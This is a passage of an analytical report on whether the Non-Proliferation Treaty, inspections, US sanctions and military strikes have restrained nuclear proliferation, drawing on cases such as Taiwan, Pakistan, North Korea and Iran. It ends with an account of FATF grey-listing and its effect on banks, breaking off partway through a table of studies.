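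The result depends on whether a state's treaty record reveals how much it wants a bomb. A government can readily join agreements on trade and the law of the sea while running a secret weapons programme. Its wishes can also change faster than its treaty record. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, politicians in Italy and Japan again debated whether to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both countries had signed. Italy ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976. A score based on decades of joining treaties would hardly change during such a debate.

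Other statistical work does not settle the matter. Fuhrmann and Lupu list 13 earlier quantitative studies of the treaty and proliferation. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. This count is weak evidence against the treaty. The studies draw on largely the same few dozen weapons programmes, so they are far from 13 independent tests, and with so few cases a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance. The data are also uncertain because governments hide when their programmes start and stop, and CSIS notes that recoding a handful of events can change a study's conclusion.

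CSIS goes further and suggests that the treaty's effect may be what the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call a fundamentally unidentified question, meaning one that no amount of the available kind of data can answer. Nobody can rerun history without the treaty, so measuring its effect would ideally require countries to have joined at random, and none did. One government joined because it had no interest in a bomb. Another wanted a bomb but gave in to pressure from its allies, then found that inspections made cheating too risky. In a third country, a new leader regretted a predecessor's signature but feared that expelling the inspectors would reveal his plans. All three appear in the data as members without a weapon, and each would claim that it never wanted one. Even so, CSIS considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far.

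Comparing members with outsiders also measures only the effect of a country's own membership, while a coalition would want to know the effect of the whole regime. Suppliers that refuse to sell enrichment equipment refuse outsiders too, and the United States has threatened friendly countries both inside and outside the treaty. If that pressure stopped some outsiders from getting nuclear weapons, the comparison understates the regime's effect. Hidden preferences probably bias the comparison in the other direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

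### Other reasons for restraint

Apart from the treaty, the simplest explanation for the small number of nuclear powers is that few states wanted the bomb. Only about 30 are known to have explored a nuclear weapon at all. Etel Solingen and Jacques Hymans, whom CSIS counts among the treaty's sceptics, look for the cause inside countries. Solingen argues that governments which depend on foreign trade and investment avoid weapons programmes because these would drive both away. Hymans argues that few leaders have the mix of national pride and fear of a rival that makes them want the bomb. These accounts probably explain most of the states that never explored a weapon. But the treaty can also reduce interest in the bomb, because a government that can trust its neighbour's declarations has less reason to want one.

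Technical difficulty explains less of why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium is the hardest part of building a bomb, and 31 countries had some ability to do one or the other at some point between 1939 and 2012. Only ten countries have built a weapon, the present nine and South Africa. Libya, which had money but few engineers, may have failed because the work was too difficult, but difficulty cannot explain why Japan and Germany have no weapons.

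American protection is a more plausible reason for those two. An ally that trusts the United States to defend it has less need of its own bomb, and one that depends on the United States has a lot to lose by starting a secret programme. South Korea began one after the United States announced in 1970 that it would withdraw a division of troops, and ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure. Polls there have for years found majority support for a national bomb, which suggests that South Korea's restraint depends more on American protection than on belief in the treaty. But much of the world is outside these alliances. Sweden and Switzerland, both neutral at the time, explored building nuclear weapons and gave up the effort.

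Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, trace the restraint to a deal between the two superpowers. Both had seen their alliances suffer when an ally got its own bomb, and China's first test in 1964 surprised them. They agreed to stop more countries from following, much as rival firms in a cartel agree to police the market. Coercing every state would have taken too many resources, so they also offered peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks, which most states accepted willingly, and pressured only the few that did not. In terms of the joining condition from the previous section, most states had a low enough *V* to join for the treaty's ordinary benefits, which left the superpowers free to raise *pS* for the rest.

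Coe and Vaynman found support for their theory in the treaty's negotiation and in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. They inferred this from their model rather than measuring it directly, and the conclusion depends on counting superpower pressure as part of the regime. Someone who regards that pressure as ordinary great-power politics could accept all their evidence and still think the treaty itself mattered little. CSIS raises a stronger objection, that the treaty survived the end of the Cold War. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined in the 1990s, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. By then, either states had other motives or the habit of cooperation had outlasted the rivalry that produced it.

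### What inspections contribute

Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the treaty and the IAEA should be judged on whether they expose cheating so that others can act, since neither was designed to punish anyone. They think critics who call the treaty a scrap of paper because it has no enforcement body of its own are judging it by the wrong standard.

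The regime's work can be divided into screening, monitoring and verification. Screening means judging how likely a state is to cheat, based on whether it joins and how many of the regime's further agreements it accepts. Other governments could infer something about India's intentions, for example, from its refusal to sign. Monitoring is the routine collection of data on declared material, and verification is the investigation of discrepancies. In 1992 inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated, and the following year the International Atomic Energy Agency took the case to the Security Council.

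Such findings matter because of a circular problem that Peh and Park draw from earlier work. Governments comply when they expect cheats to be punished, but punishing cheats is practical only when most governments comply. A credible inspection report makes punishment easier, since enforcers can see whom to target and can more easily persuade others to join them. It also reassures members that their neighbours are complying. An inspectorate with no stake in the outcome is more useful here than a rival's intelligence service. When North Korea complained that the IAEA was a tool of the United States, few governments believed it.

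This defence of the inspectors is reasonable, but it holds the regime to a lower standard than the one set out at the start, which counts a state that is caught and then builds the bomb anyway as a failure. Exposure helps only if someone acts on it. Others also often discover a programme before the inspectors do. War exposed Iraq's programme, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Israeli intelligence found the Syrian reactor. The IAEA's clearest contribution usually comes after that, when it can document the details or confirm that a programme has ended, as it did in Iraq in the 1990s and in Libya after 2003. Even a thorough inspection may not determine what governments do. In early 2003 UN inspectors in Iraq found no evidence of active weapons programmes, and the United States invaded anyway.

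Governments that enforce the treaty sometimes prefer to keep violations secret. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in 2018 that publicity about a violation can damage a regime in two ways. Neighbours who learn that a rival is building a bomb may feel threatened enough to build one too, and members who learn that cheating is common may conclude that the rules are not worth keeping. A government does well to publicise a violation it can still reverse, but when it cannot, it may protect the regime better by keeping quiet and leaving the facts in doubt. In their case studies, the United States held back what it knew about other states' nuclear efforts when disclosure would have done this kind of damage.

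The Israeli case illustrates this reasoning. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told President Nixon that if the United States could not stop Israel from possessing nuclear weapons, it should at least keep the fact from becoming publicly established. Israel has since neither confirmed nor denied having them. Carnegie and Carson warn that hiding violations can harm the regime in the longer run. It also makes compliance harder to measure, because governments deliberately conceal some violations. These problems are an argument for leaving inspections to an international agency, which has less freedom than a government to withhold what it finds.

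### The failed conference of 2026

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and by custom they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. Diplomats from 130 states negotiated for four weeks in New York but ended without agreement on 22 May 2026, the third failure in a row. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it had occupied.

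Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle this time was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Anonymous diplomats told them that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it and complained that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to the meeting, so no country had to block it openly. He then asked for agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran refused, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

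Analysts disagree about how much this reveals. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Chatham House thinks the talks might have failed even without the dispute over Iran. The drafts support that view. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight, and a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme disappeared, apparently because Russia objected. The five nuclear-weapon states cooperated only on removing specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February with nothing to replace it.

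This is bad news if Coe and Vaynman are right that the regime depends on cooperation between the strongest powers. In 1985, Washington and Moscow set aside their disputes and helped the review conference reach consensus, although their arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor four years earlier. In 2026, however, the two governments could not agree to mention North Korea.

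A failed conference has no legal effect, however. The treaty remains in force indefinitely, and inspectors' rights do not depend on a final document. SWP (2026), a German research institute, distinguishes the treaty's strategic core, which matters most to members' daily security policy, from the political arguments that dominate review conferences. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment calls the treaty bent rather than broken but warns that its long-term health is not assured. The record so far supports the calmer view, since no state withdrew after the conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed.

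Peh and Park note that some scholars and activist groups favour withdrawing from the treaty or replacing it, with complaints that include its unequal rules and the slow pace of disarmament. States that left for those reasons would not necessarily want a bomb, but they would weaken the broad voluntary membership that makes it feasible to put pressure on the rest. Experts cited by L'Orient Today fear that some non-nuclear states may begin to question whether non-proliferation is still the best guarantee of their security. Iran's case is more immediate. If its parliament passes the withdrawal bill and the government gives notice, its treaty obligations would end three months later. Inspectors have already lost track of its uranium, and the next review conference is not due until 2031.

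## Do sanctions stop states that are set on building a bomb?

If Iran leaves the treaty, other governments will probably respond with more sanctions. Sanctions have rarely worked against states that have already begun work on a bomb. Nicholas Miller examined 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on a state with an active nuclear weapons programme, and they succeeded in only three. Matthew Fuhrmann gives these figures in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea from 2002.

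Miller argues in a 2014 article that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. This deterrent effect is hard to see because the states that fear sanctions most never start a programme, and so are never sanctioned. Miller regards US sanctions policy as one of the great American successes of the past half-century.

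A success rate of one in seven also measures only one use of sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* describes a framework by the researcher Rishika Chauhun in which governments use sanctions to coerce the target into changing course, constrain what it can do, deter future offences, or just demonstrate a response. Sanctions that fail to coerce North Korea may still slow it down, and may worry another government that is considering a bomb.

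### Why dependence on the United States matters

Miller's argument is about *p* and *S* in the joining condition, *A + B + pS > V*. A state that depends heavily on the United States has a lot to lose from American sanctions, so *S* is large. He measures dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. South Korea scored high on all of these measures in the 1970s, while Iran scored high on none after its revolution. He adds that dependent governments are also more likely to take American-backed norms seriously.

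For a long time *p* was low. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened a state over a bomb programme, and President Nixon took little interest in the subject until India's test in 1974. Congress then began passing laws that made punishment mandatory. Highsmith (2023), in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, explains that once reliable information shows a state has crossed one of the legal lines, the president must make a formal determination and cannot simply decline to apply the law. A state that left the NPT and its inspections would lose American arms sales even if it never did any weapons work.

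The harshest of these laws, the Glenn Amendment, applies when a state explodes a nuclear device. It ends military sales and most aid, bars American banks from lending to the government, blocks many high-technology exports, and requires the United States to oppose loans from international lenders. Food and humanitarian aid are exempt. Some have called it a "death sentence", partly because the president cannot waive it after a test. Most of the other laws allow a waiver if the president finds that a penalty would damage important American interests, so an ally has some reason to hope it will avoid those penalties.

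Civil nuclear power makes a state more dependent on foreign suppliers. According to a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, few countries export reactors, the most common type runs on enriched uranium that its owners usually import, and Washington has used this dependence to press Japan, South Korea and Sweden. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue a bomb or, if they did pursue one, to succeed. Many analysts have feared that nuclear power makes weapons easier to build, since it trains engineers, produces plutonium and gives a government an excuse to buy sensitive equipment. Miller accepts that it brings technical skill but argues that it also restrains states, because reactors attract foreign intelligence services and inspectors, which makes a secret weapons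 effort more likely to be discovered, and because they give the state an expensive industry to lose.

The evidence on civil nuclear help is mixed, however. In earlier work, Fuhrmann linked peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements to a higher chance of proliferation. There are also only a few dozen weapons programmes to study, so a finding of no significant difference does not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

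### How Miller looked for success that leaves no trace

Miller tested whether a credible threat of sanctions deters states from seeking a bomb, using a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. If it does, dependence on the United States should have made a state less likely to seek a bomb after Congress acted, and should have mattered much less before then.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 states depend on the United States and 50 do not. Before 1976, five states in each group start a bomb programme. Afterwards, three of the independent states do so and none of the dependent ones. The fall from five to three among the independent states reflects whatever changed for everyone, such as the treaty or a calmer world. If only those changes had affected the dependent states, three of them would have started programmes too. The threat of sanctions therefore accounts for at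 most three of the five programmes that disappeared from the dependent group.

As predicted, dependence on the United States was associated with fewer nuclear weapons programmes after 1976, and this held when the model included NPT membership. Both factors significantly reduced the odds of a programme. According to Brown University, only Iran and Iraq started programmes after 1980, and neither depended much on the United States. Syria, which built a secret reactor later, did not depend on it either. No country firmly aligned with Washington has started a programme since the late 1970s.

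The theory also explains the few times that sanctions stopped a programme already under way. A government that expected a penalty has no reason to change its mind when the penalty arrives, but one that underestimated the risk may. South Korea and Taiwan both began their programmes before Congress had made the threat of sanctions believable. Iraq and, for a time, Iran faced much wider international sanctions than they had probably expected.

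### What the reviewers disputed

The reviewers in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable mostly found Miller's argument convincing, but they questioned how much of the effect was due to sanctions. Fuhrmann pointed out that the NPT took effect in 1970, only six years before Miller's dividing line, so the difference across that line might reflect the treaty's influence. Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone was not enough. Fuhrmann's point still has some force, because the treaty may have made sanctions easier to justify.

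Julia Macdonald noted that the main suppliers of nuclear equipment began to coordinate their export rules in the same years, through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Miller has a strong answer. Those rules applied to all states, so they do not explain why only American allies stopped starting programmes. Macdonald also objected that Miller often infers that a government believed a threat from the fact that it complied, though a state may believe a threat and defy it, or comply for other reasons. Miller agreed that more evidence from inside those governments would have helped, and attributed the gap to closed archives and his limited knowledge of languages.

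Jayita Sarkar, a historian, thought the policy was far less universal in practice than on paper. After a 1978 law tightened the rules, the Carter administration waived them to keep nuclear fuel flowing to India. In 1979 Washington stayed quiet in public about a suspected South African nuclear test. European firms kept exporting sensitive nuclear plants despite American protests. Miller conceded the exceptions but maintained that the policy had made a big difference. Before 1980, European allies sold enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries, including Pakistan and Iraq, but he knew of no clear state-sponsored sale after that.

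Another weakness of Miller's measure of dependence is that American troops give a government something to lose but also protect it, so a well-guarded ally may skip the bomb because it feels safe. His comparison over time reduces this problem, because most of the alliances were older than the sanctions laws, but does not remove it. South Korea began its programme when Washington was withdrawing soldiers, and fear of losing the rest may have influenced it as much as fear of losing trade.

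### Taiwan gave way twice

Taiwan began secret nuclear work after China's first test in 1964. It joined the NPT but lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, and afterwards relied increasingly on the United States for weapons, an export market and fuel for its power reactors. By 1976 inspectors and American intelligence suspected that it was preparing to extract plutonium. Under American pressure, the government promised that September not to engage in reprocessing, and in 1977 it closed a laboratory and temporarily shut down its research reactor.

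Taiwan continued the work more quietly. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor for good.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, treats Taiwan as a dependent state that underestimated the risk of sanctions and stopped its weapons work when it understood that risk. The outcome supports him, but the twelve years it took show that *p*, the expected risk of sanctions, combines two probabilities, that Washington will find out and that it will then punish the government. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the earlier threats and thought it could hide its work, or feared that the United States would abandon it even if it complied. Either would explain its return to secret work after 1977. If nobody inside the programme had talked,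 the threat of sanctions might have failed without anyone noticing.

### Pakistan and the cost of an exception

Pakistan's president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after a war in which Pakistan lost its eastern half. India's test two years later made him more determined. He ordered a plutonium plant from France. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1977 and pressed France to cancel the sale. France backed out in 1978, and American aid resumed. In April 1979 the United States cut off aid again, because Pakistan was building a uranium enrichment plant with designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

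In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress waived its nuclear sanctions on Pakistan, and the Reagan administration began a $3.2 billion aid programme. A 1985 law, the Pressler Amendment, made further aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989. In October 1990, the year after the last Soviet soldier left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify it again, and the aid stopped. By then American officials believed that Pakistan could assemble a bomb. Pakistan tested several in May 1998, two weeks after India's tests.

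The 1998 nuclear tests by India and Pakistan triggered sanctions on both countries under the Glenn Amendment. The president had no power to waive them, so within months Congress began passing laws that let him do so. George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he wanted Pakistani help against the Taliban. India later received an exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rule that a buyer must accept inspections on all its nuclear material, after what Highsmith calls a heavy American lobbying effort.

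Miller argues that US help for Pakistan in the 1980s did not show a lack of commitment to non-proliferation, since the proxy war against the Soviet Union had to come first. Sarkar replies that a policy which always gives way to other interests is selective, whatever officials intended. Sarkar's view is more useful to a government estimating its risk of sanctions, because that government cares about what Washington will do when non-proliferation conflicts with another goal. Pakistan's experience showed that a strategically useful state could expect an exemption. The exemption also had consequences outside Pakistan, because Khan's network later sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

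Pakistan is also a reason for caution about offering rewards. Andrew Coe argued in the roundtable that rewards should work as well as sanctions if they are large and believable, and that they failed with Pakistan because it expected to receive them whether or not it stopped. Miller partly agrees. He thinks a stronger formal alliance might have changed Pakistan's decision, but the United States never offered one.

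### North Korea built its arsenal under UN sanctions

North Korea traded almost nothing with the United States, so American sanctions alone had little trade to cut off. The Agreed Framework of 1994 did more for a time. Under it, North Korea stopped producing plutonium in return for energy supplies and progress towards normal relations. According to *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020), the deal worked for a few years, then broke down because both sides failed to comply. Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, and North Korea began a secret enrichment programme. Miller, in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), puts the American delays first and credits the deal with freezing the plutonium programme for eight years. After it collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and, in October 2006, tested a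 bomb.

The Security Council imposed sanctions that month and tightened them after each of the next five tests. The 2016 and 2017 sanctions went furthest, banning exports of coal, textiles and seafood and limiting imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. China, which handles well over 90% of North Korea's trade, enforced them seriously for a while, and North Korean exports fell by more than 80% in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un asked Donald Trump to lift the main 2016 and 2017 sanctions in return for closing the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Trump wanted more, and the talks collapsed. Kim's request is the best evidence that the sanctions hurt. It also suggests that they could have secured a limit on the programme, though probably not an end to it, since Kim did not offer to give up the weapons he already had.

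After that, enforcement weakened. China wants neither a collapse on its border nor American troops close to it, and it let much of the illicit trade continue. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions after a series of missile tests. Russia then began buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that in 2024 North Korea sent Russia up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds, and Russia supplied more than a million barrels of refined oil, at least twice the yearly limit. In March of that year Russia's veto ended the UN expert panel, with China abstaining, and in June Russia and North Korea signed a defence treaty.

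The monitoring team that replaced the UN panel on North Korea has better access to allied intelligence but less authority. The panel included Chinese and Russian experts and could question any government on the Security Council's behalf. The United States and ten of its allies set up the new team, so Russia and China can dismiss its findings as partisan, and governments that want to trade with North Korea have an excuse to ignore them.

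North Korea also raises money by stealing cryptocurrency, which border controls do not stop. In February 2025 its hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that North Korea stole about $2 billion in 2025, half as much again as in 2024, and at least $6.75 billion over all years. The 2025 total is at least two and a half times what the monitoring team thinks all of North Korea's overseas labourers earned that year. The thieves do not keep the full value, because launderers take a share and exchanges freeze some of the coins. Even so, member governments told the UN panel before it closed that cybercrime paid for around 40% of the weapons programmes.

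Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, though nobody can say how many more warheads it would have built without them. Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deters states that trade with the coalition. He recognises that this argument is limited by the case of North Korea, which had the least to lose from sanctions and has become the most dangerous holdout.

### Iran struck a bargain, then enriched uranium to 60%

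Iran was largely insulated from American pressure. The United States had imposed sanctions on it since the 1979 revolution, with little effect on its nuclear plans. The pressure became serious when others joined. The Security Council passed its first sanctions in 2006, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. In the deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, to stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it, and to accept unusually strict inspections. In return, the UN and European sanctions ended. Miller considers inducements important here as well as pressure, because Iran kept its enrichment plants and received real economic relief.

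Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) treats Iran's return to prohibited enrichment as a response to the renewed American sanctions. The timing supports that reading, since Iran stayed within the deal's limits for another year, until mid-2019. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, but most of the work is done by 60%.

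The collapse of the deal shows that the joining condition is incomplete. Miller's essay for CNAS argues that a threat works only if the target believes it can avoid the penalty by complying. If *q* is the chance that the sanction falls on a state even if it complies, the threat is worth only *(p − q)S*. In the earlier example, a state valued staying out at 9 billion dollars, had 5 billion in other reasons to join, and faced a sanction costing 8 billion. If it put the chance of punishment for staying out at three in four, the threat was worth 6 billion and it joined. If it also sees a one in two chance of suffering the same sanction after joining, the threat is worth only 2 billion and it stays out.

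Miller lists the cases that have increased *q*. Iraq dismantled its programmes after 1991 but remained under sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that same year, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of US non-proliferation policy to the country's material power and to a domestic consensus that made its promises believable. If each president may cancel the last one's deals, other states have less reason to believe those promises, even though US power remains.

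By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs by the agency's measure if enriched further. Enriching to that level under inspection does not by itself break the safeguards rules. American intelligence agencies had judged that spring that Iran was not building a weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

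The UN sanctions then returned under a clause in the 2015 deal. The negotiators had foreseen that Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so they agreed that if any party to the deal complained, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The clause legally bypassed the veto but could not make states enforce the sanctions. Russia and China declared the move void, and China went on buying most of the oil that Iran exports.

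On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war, again while talks were under way. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites in 2025, but never to the bombed plants, and they have since lost access to the undamaged sites too. The agency can still see damaged buildings, blocked tunnel entrances and new construction in satellite photographs. It cannot confirm how much of the uranium enriched to 60% survives or where it is. Nor can it confirm how many centrifuges Iran has, because it lost sight of their production in 2021. It has also never visited an enrichment site that Iran announced just before the 2025 attack.

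### Does force complete the leverage or teach states to arm?

Supporters of the attacks can argue that force works where sanctions cannot. Sanctions do little harm to a state that trades little with the coalition, but bombs can still destroy its plants. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. The 1991 war and the inspections after it ended Iraq's programme. Nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Libya, already weary of sanctions, announced that it would disarm. In November 2025 Iran's foreign minister said that his country was not enriching uranium anywhere, because its facilities had been attacked. Neither sanctions nor the 2015 deal had ever stopped enrichment completely. On this view, the prospect of an attack also makes a state take any later offer of a deal more seriously.

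Opponents reply that an attack can make a state determined to build a bomb. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government started a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but that Iraq was close to a bomb ten years later. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) therefore weighs methods for rolling back an active programme by their risks as well as their chances of success. For years, North Korean officials have cited the fate of Iraq and Libya as the reason to keep their weapons.

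The formula for sanctions also applies to force, with *S* now the damage from an attack. The threat of attack deters only if arming makes an attack more likely and complying makes it less likely. Iran suffered two attacks during negotiations, while North Korea, with dozens of warheads, has suffered none. A government that takes these two cases at face value will conclude that the danger comes before the first bomb, and that it should build one quickly and in secret.

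North Korea and Iran are harder to compare than they look, because North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul long before it had a bomb. The Clinton administration decided against striking Yongbyon in 1994 partly for that reason. A government that expects foreign spies to find its programme might also draw the opposite lesson from Iran and never start. Too little time has passed to know which lesson other states have drawn.

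The attacks' effect on inspections is easier to judge. Before June 2025 the agency could say where Iran's enriched uranium was, and now it cannot. If the surviving material is deep underground and Iran is watched too closely to use it, the attacks delayed a bomb by years but left inspectors unable to track the uranium. If Iran has moved some of it to a small hidden plant, the coalition may not learn that the attacks failed until Iran tests a bomb. The attacks also divided the governments that would have to enforce any settlement. Russia and China had backed the UN sanctions of 2006 to 2010 but condemned the bombing of sites under inspection, and the dispute contributed to the failure of the 2026 review conference.

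The next states to consider a bomb may be friends of the United States. Highsmith wrote his survey of the sanctions laws because South Koreans were openly discussing a weapon of their own and Saudi Arabia had hinted at an interest. Both countries depend on the United States for their defence, so Miller's theory predicts that neither will start a weapons programme. That prediction assumes they still believe an American president would punish them for starting one and protect them if they refrained.

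## Does FATF listing change what states do about illicit money?

Sanctions on Iran and North Korea lasted only as long as governments chose to enforce them, whereas the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) relies mostly on banks to punish countries. It publishes the names of countries whose defences against illicit money it considers weak, and expects banks elsewhere to become warier of doing business there. Many governments change their laws to get off its lists. Researchers disagree about whether banks do less business with listed countries, and about how much criminal money the new laws stop.

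### How fewer than 40 members set rules for nearly everyone

The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989 with a one-year mandate to study how drug traffickers launder money, or disguise its criminal origin, and it has operated ever since. Its members, still fewer than 40 governments plus two regional organisations, agreed on 40 Recommendations, which now also cover terrorist financing and payments for weapons of mass destruction. A country that follows them makes laundering and terrorist financing crimes, obliges banks to find out who really owns an account, and runs an office that collects reports of suspicious transactions.

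Most governments outside FATF belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same rules, and about 200 jurisdictions in all have promised to follow them. Only FATF's members decide whom to list. Outsiders tolerate this largely because the members include the United States, Britain and the biggest economies of the European Union, which control the financial hubs that Farrell and Newman describe.

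About every ten years, a team of experts from other countries evaluates each jurisdiction. They grade its laws against the Recommendations and its results in practice on 11 outcomes, such as whether courts convict launderers and whether the authorities recover criminal money. A government with enough poor grades usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF asks it to commit to an action plan with deadlines and puts it on the grey list. It comes off the list when it has finished the plan and a visiting team has confirmed the changes. A government that does not cooperate may go on the blacklist. In the most serious cases, FATF calls on all countries to take countermeasures, such as refusing to let the target's banks open branches.

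Any penalty for a grey-listed country comes from private banks. Suppose a carpet exporter in Nepal expects a payment from a German shop. Her bank in Kathmandu probably has no direct link to the shop's bank, so it uses an account at a large international bank, called a correspondent. The correspondent earns little from this business and risks heavy fines if dirty money passes through. Once Nepal is on the grey list, the correspondent may ask for more documents, charge more, or close the account, which bankers call de-risking. Any of these would hurt the exporter, though the failings were those of Nepal's regulators.

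Few rules oblige the correspondent to do any of this. In the United States, grey-listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected to the country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). In Britain, under regulations that took effect on 30 June 2026, a listing now triggers mandatory extra checks only if the country is on the blacklist, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Banks must still look harder at any customer they judge to be high-risk, so a cautious bank may go on treating the grey list as a warning.

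### The first blacklist and the present lists

FATF at first relied on peer pressure. In June 2000 it began publicly naming "non-cooperative countries and territories", starting with 15 that included Russia, Israel, Panama, the Philippines and the Cayman Islands. By September 2001 it had named 23. Several responded quickly. FATF gave the Philippines until 30 September 2001 to pass a law against money laundering or face countermeasures, and its president signed one on 29 September. FATF called for countermeasures against only Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Nauru, a Pacific island that had licensed hundreds of banks with no physical presence anywhere, eventually abolished them. But the United States had also acted against Nauru on its own, so the change cannot be credited to FATF's list alone.

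FATF removed Myanmar, the last country on that list, in October 2006. Governments on the list had complained that FATF, which had not admitted them, judged them more harshly than its own members. The present system, in place since 2010, starts from evaluations that members also undergo, and FATF has since grey-listed several members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa.

After FATF's October 2026 meeting, the blacklist still had three names. FATF wants countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, the only two states ever to face them under the present system, and extra checks on Myanmar. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 names on the grey list in June. In October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, leaving 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon,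 Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

More than half of those 18, including Angola, Iraq, Kenya, Nepal and Vietnam, were on the grey list in the 2010s, completed an action plan, and left. Their return suggests that the improvements made under a plan often do not last. But some may have been relisted without getting any worse, because FATF began grading results as well as laws in 2013.

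### Do banks punish listed countries?

Five studies show how widely the answers differ. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) counted the payments that banks sent through SWIFT. Morse (2019) looked at cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of international bank lending. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied all kinds of foreign investment for the International Monetary Fund. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) reran Morse's analysis with more countries and then looked for harm elsewhere. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, focused on the moment FATF publishes a listing.

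| Study | What it measured | Change after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Number of SWIFT payments each month, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | Bank liabilities each quarter, 2010–2015 | About 15% lower |
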